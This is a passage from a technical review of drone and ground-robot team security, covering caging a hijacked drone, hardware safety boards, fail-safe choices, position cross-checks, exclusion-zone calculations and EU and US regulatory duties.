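The attack's practical importance is also doubtful because the same formula gives p = 0.5 with no malicious drones at all, so imitation alone would make the drones' reports almost worthless. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to their imitation rule, but a sensible designer would not use a rule that fails without an attack. The companion article presents the attack as a threat to consensus-based sensing in general, but the more detailed paper excludes teams that combine reports by averaging. The simplest defense may be for each drone to send its original observation separately from any opinion formed by listening to others.

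### Steering a hijacked drone

A hijacked drone can still fly into someone after its team has identified it and begun ignoring its messages. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (July 2026) proposes using the drone's own collision avoidance to contain it. The adversary controls where the drone tries to go, but a separate low-level program still pushes it away from nearby drones. The other drones position themselves so that these pushes keep it inside a permitted area.

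At each step,

next position = current position + adversary's command + push from the defenders

The defenders know only the maximum size of the command in advance, so they choose positions that would keep the drone inside the area whatever the adversary ordered. In the paper's simulation, the area was a disk with a radius of 1.15 units, and the adversary could move the drone by up to 0.07 units per step. If the drone was 1.10 units from the center, an outward command could take it to 1.17, so the defenders had to push it inward by at least 0.02. Near the center, they did not have to push. A stronger push in one direction can also move the drone toward a chosen destination, such as a landing site.

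This turns an attack on collision avoidance into a defense. The outside robots in SwarmFlawFinder and RSFuzz moved honest drones in much the same way. Unlike a StringNet, the cage needs no physical barrier, but the defenders have to fly close to a machine that an adversary controls.

The evidence comes from a single two-dimensional simulated setup with five defenders, one hijacked drone and one random seed. The method fails if the adversary has also compromised the avoidance program, because the drone then no longer reacts to the defenders. This follows from the paper's assumptions, but the simulation did not test it. An intruder with full administrative access, like that obtained on the Unitree robots, might well be able to change the program. The defenders also could not cage a drone that has no avoidance program.

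In the version without a central computer, the defenders estimate their total push by averaging messages from their neighbors, without a filter such as W-MSR. A second compromised drone among the defenders could send a false message that makes the cage appear tight when it has a gap.

Hardware could make the avoidance layer harder to compromise. Borghoff and colleagues propose an analog circuit board between each vehicle's controller and its motors. Separate circuits on the board limit thrust, react to excessive tilt, keep the vehicle away from nearby obstacles and cut the power if it overheats. Any one of them can block a command, and an intruder cannot rewrite them over a network. But the board cannot check whether a mission makes sense, so a drone could still fly safely to the wrong place.

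One circuit monitors a continuous radio tone and makes the vehicle land or shut down if the tone stops. This would stop a hijacked drone even if its software no longer responded to the operator's commands, but a jammer that blocked the tone could also bring down drones that had not been hijacked. The paper illustrates the design with a case study and does not report a test against attackers.

### Hovering, landing or returning

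When a drone loses its radio link, its fail-safe has to respond even though it cannot easily distinguish jamming from an obstruction such as a hill. The right response depends on which information is still reliable and what is below the drone.

| Response | What it requires | Main danger | How an adversary might trigger or exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | A way to hold position, and battery power | Drifting, or running out of power over people | Interrupt the control link for long enough to drain the battery |
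| Land | A clear surface below, and a way to measure height | Coming down on people, a road or water | Jam the satellite signal so that the drone gives up its mission |
| Return | A correct position, a clear route and enough power | Flying a long way in the wrong direction | Interrupt the control link while falsifying the position |

Hovering gives the operator time and suits a brief loss of contact. It is dangerous when the satellite signal is unreliable, because a drone with no other position reference drifts with the wind. In a wind of 8 meters per second, it could drift 480 meters in a minute.

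Landing ends the flight quickly and prevents the adversary from using the drone further. But a drone can drift farther in the wind during a controlled landing than during a fall. Descending from 120 meters at 3 meters per second takes 40 seconds, and a drone that cannot hold its position could drift 320 meters in that time. A falling drone would drift a fifth as far but hit much harder. The fail-safe landings in Sydney put drones in the harbor and on nearby structures. Landing is safest when no one is anywhere the drone could reach.

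Returning saves the drone and works well if only the control link has failed. It is the worst choice when the drone's position is uncertain. It also brings many drones onto similar routes at the same time, so a team needs separate heights or departure times.

A fail-safe that protects one drone can still break the team's formation. In a ring of ten evenly spaced guard drones, each gap is 36 degrees. If an adversary makes one drone land, a gap of 72 degrees opens until the other nine spread out to 40 degrees apart. Someone who knows when the drone will land can exploit the gap before it closes. Teams can reduce the danger by keeping a spare drone ready or by having the neighbors start to close the gap as soon as a member announces a fail-safe. But if the neighbors trust every announcement, a compromised member could draw them out of position with a false one.

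It makes sense to choose the fail-safe according to what triggered it. A drone that has lost its link but has several consistent position readings can return. A drone whose readings conflict should not travel far using any of them. It should hold its position by camera, or land if the area below is closed to people. Designers also have to limit how easily an adversary can trigger the fail-safe, since an adversary could use it to end the mission.

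### Checking positions independently

A second satellite receiver on the same drone adds little protection, because one false signal can deceive both. A useful check needs a measurement that the same false signal cannot alter. The drone can compare camera images of the ground with a stored map, track its recent movement with inertial sensors, or measure its distance to a teammate by radio or laser.

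In the earlier formation example, an 8-meter satellite error made a neighbor 10 meters away appear to be 18 meters away. A distance sensor accurate to half a meter would expose that error immediately. The same 8-meter error at a right angle to the line between the drones is harder to see, because the apparent distance becomes

√(10² + 8²) = 12.8 meters

which differs from the measured distance by only 2.8 meters. A teammate in another direction would measure a larger difference, so a team can check positions better than a single drone can.

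Each check has a weakness. Cameras work poorly in fog, in darkness and over water. Inertial errors grow with time, so they can mask a false shift that is slow enough. A compromised teammate can misreport a distance, and an adversary can also interfere with some distance sensors. The team should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to slow down and widen its spacing, not as proof that a particular member is sending false data. That response does little harm if the alarm is false, whereas blocking an uncompromised robot may open a gap.

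### Keeping people out of reach

Separation from people is the last defense, and it has to work when the others have failed. To contain a drone that keeps flying under an adversary's control, an exclusion zone must also include the distance the drone covers before someone stops it:

distance before shutoff = speed × reaction time

At 15 meters per second, a drone covers 75 meters in the 5 seconds it might take a pilot to notice the problem and stop the motors. If it then falls from 120 meters in a wind of 8 meters per second, it could drift another 64 meters, for a total of about 140 meters, plus a little from its own momentum. If the pilot needs 15 seconds, the total rises to about 290 meters. Faster detection reduces the space a team needs. A lower speed limit also helps, but only if the adversary cannot change it.

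Ground robots are easier to separate, because a fence can hold them and cutting the power usually stops them quickly. Emergency stops should use a circuit independent of the traffic server, so that whoever controls the server cannot disable them.

### Legal duties and their dates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products with software and a data connection, including consumer drones and warehouse robots. It entered into force on December 10, 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products sold before that date. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

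The main duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorized access and provide security updates, generally for at least five years. A robot with the same built-in key as every other unit would probably not meet these rules. The reporting duty is narrower. It would not cover a flaw that researchers had found but that there was no evidence anyone had exploited, like the one in DJI's Bluetooth software.

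The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 20, 2027. It is relevant here mainly to ground robots, since aviation rules govern the safety of drone flights. Manufacturers must design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. They must also protect safety-related software against corruption and ensure that the machine records evidence of interference with that software. These records could help investigators distinguish an attack from a fault.

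Neither regulation covers the military systems that face the most determined adversaries. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products made exclusively for defense or national security, along with drones certified under EU aviation law. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines designed specifically for military or police use.

In the United States, the FAA's rules for routine flight over people took effect on April 21, 2021. They sort small drones into four categories by weight, potential for injury or airworthiness certification. Where the rules allow sustained flight over an open-air gathering, the drone must have Remote ID. Under the general rules for small drones, one pilot may not fly several at once without a waiver, so a civilian operator of a drone team usually needs one.

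The American injury limits cover only the harm a drone does when it hits someone. They don't address whether an adversary can cause the collision, so a drone that accepts a false satellite position can still meet them. The pilot also has a broader duty to ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard to people or property if control is lost "for any reason". This includes an attack, but the pilot is left to work out how far a hijacked drone could fly.
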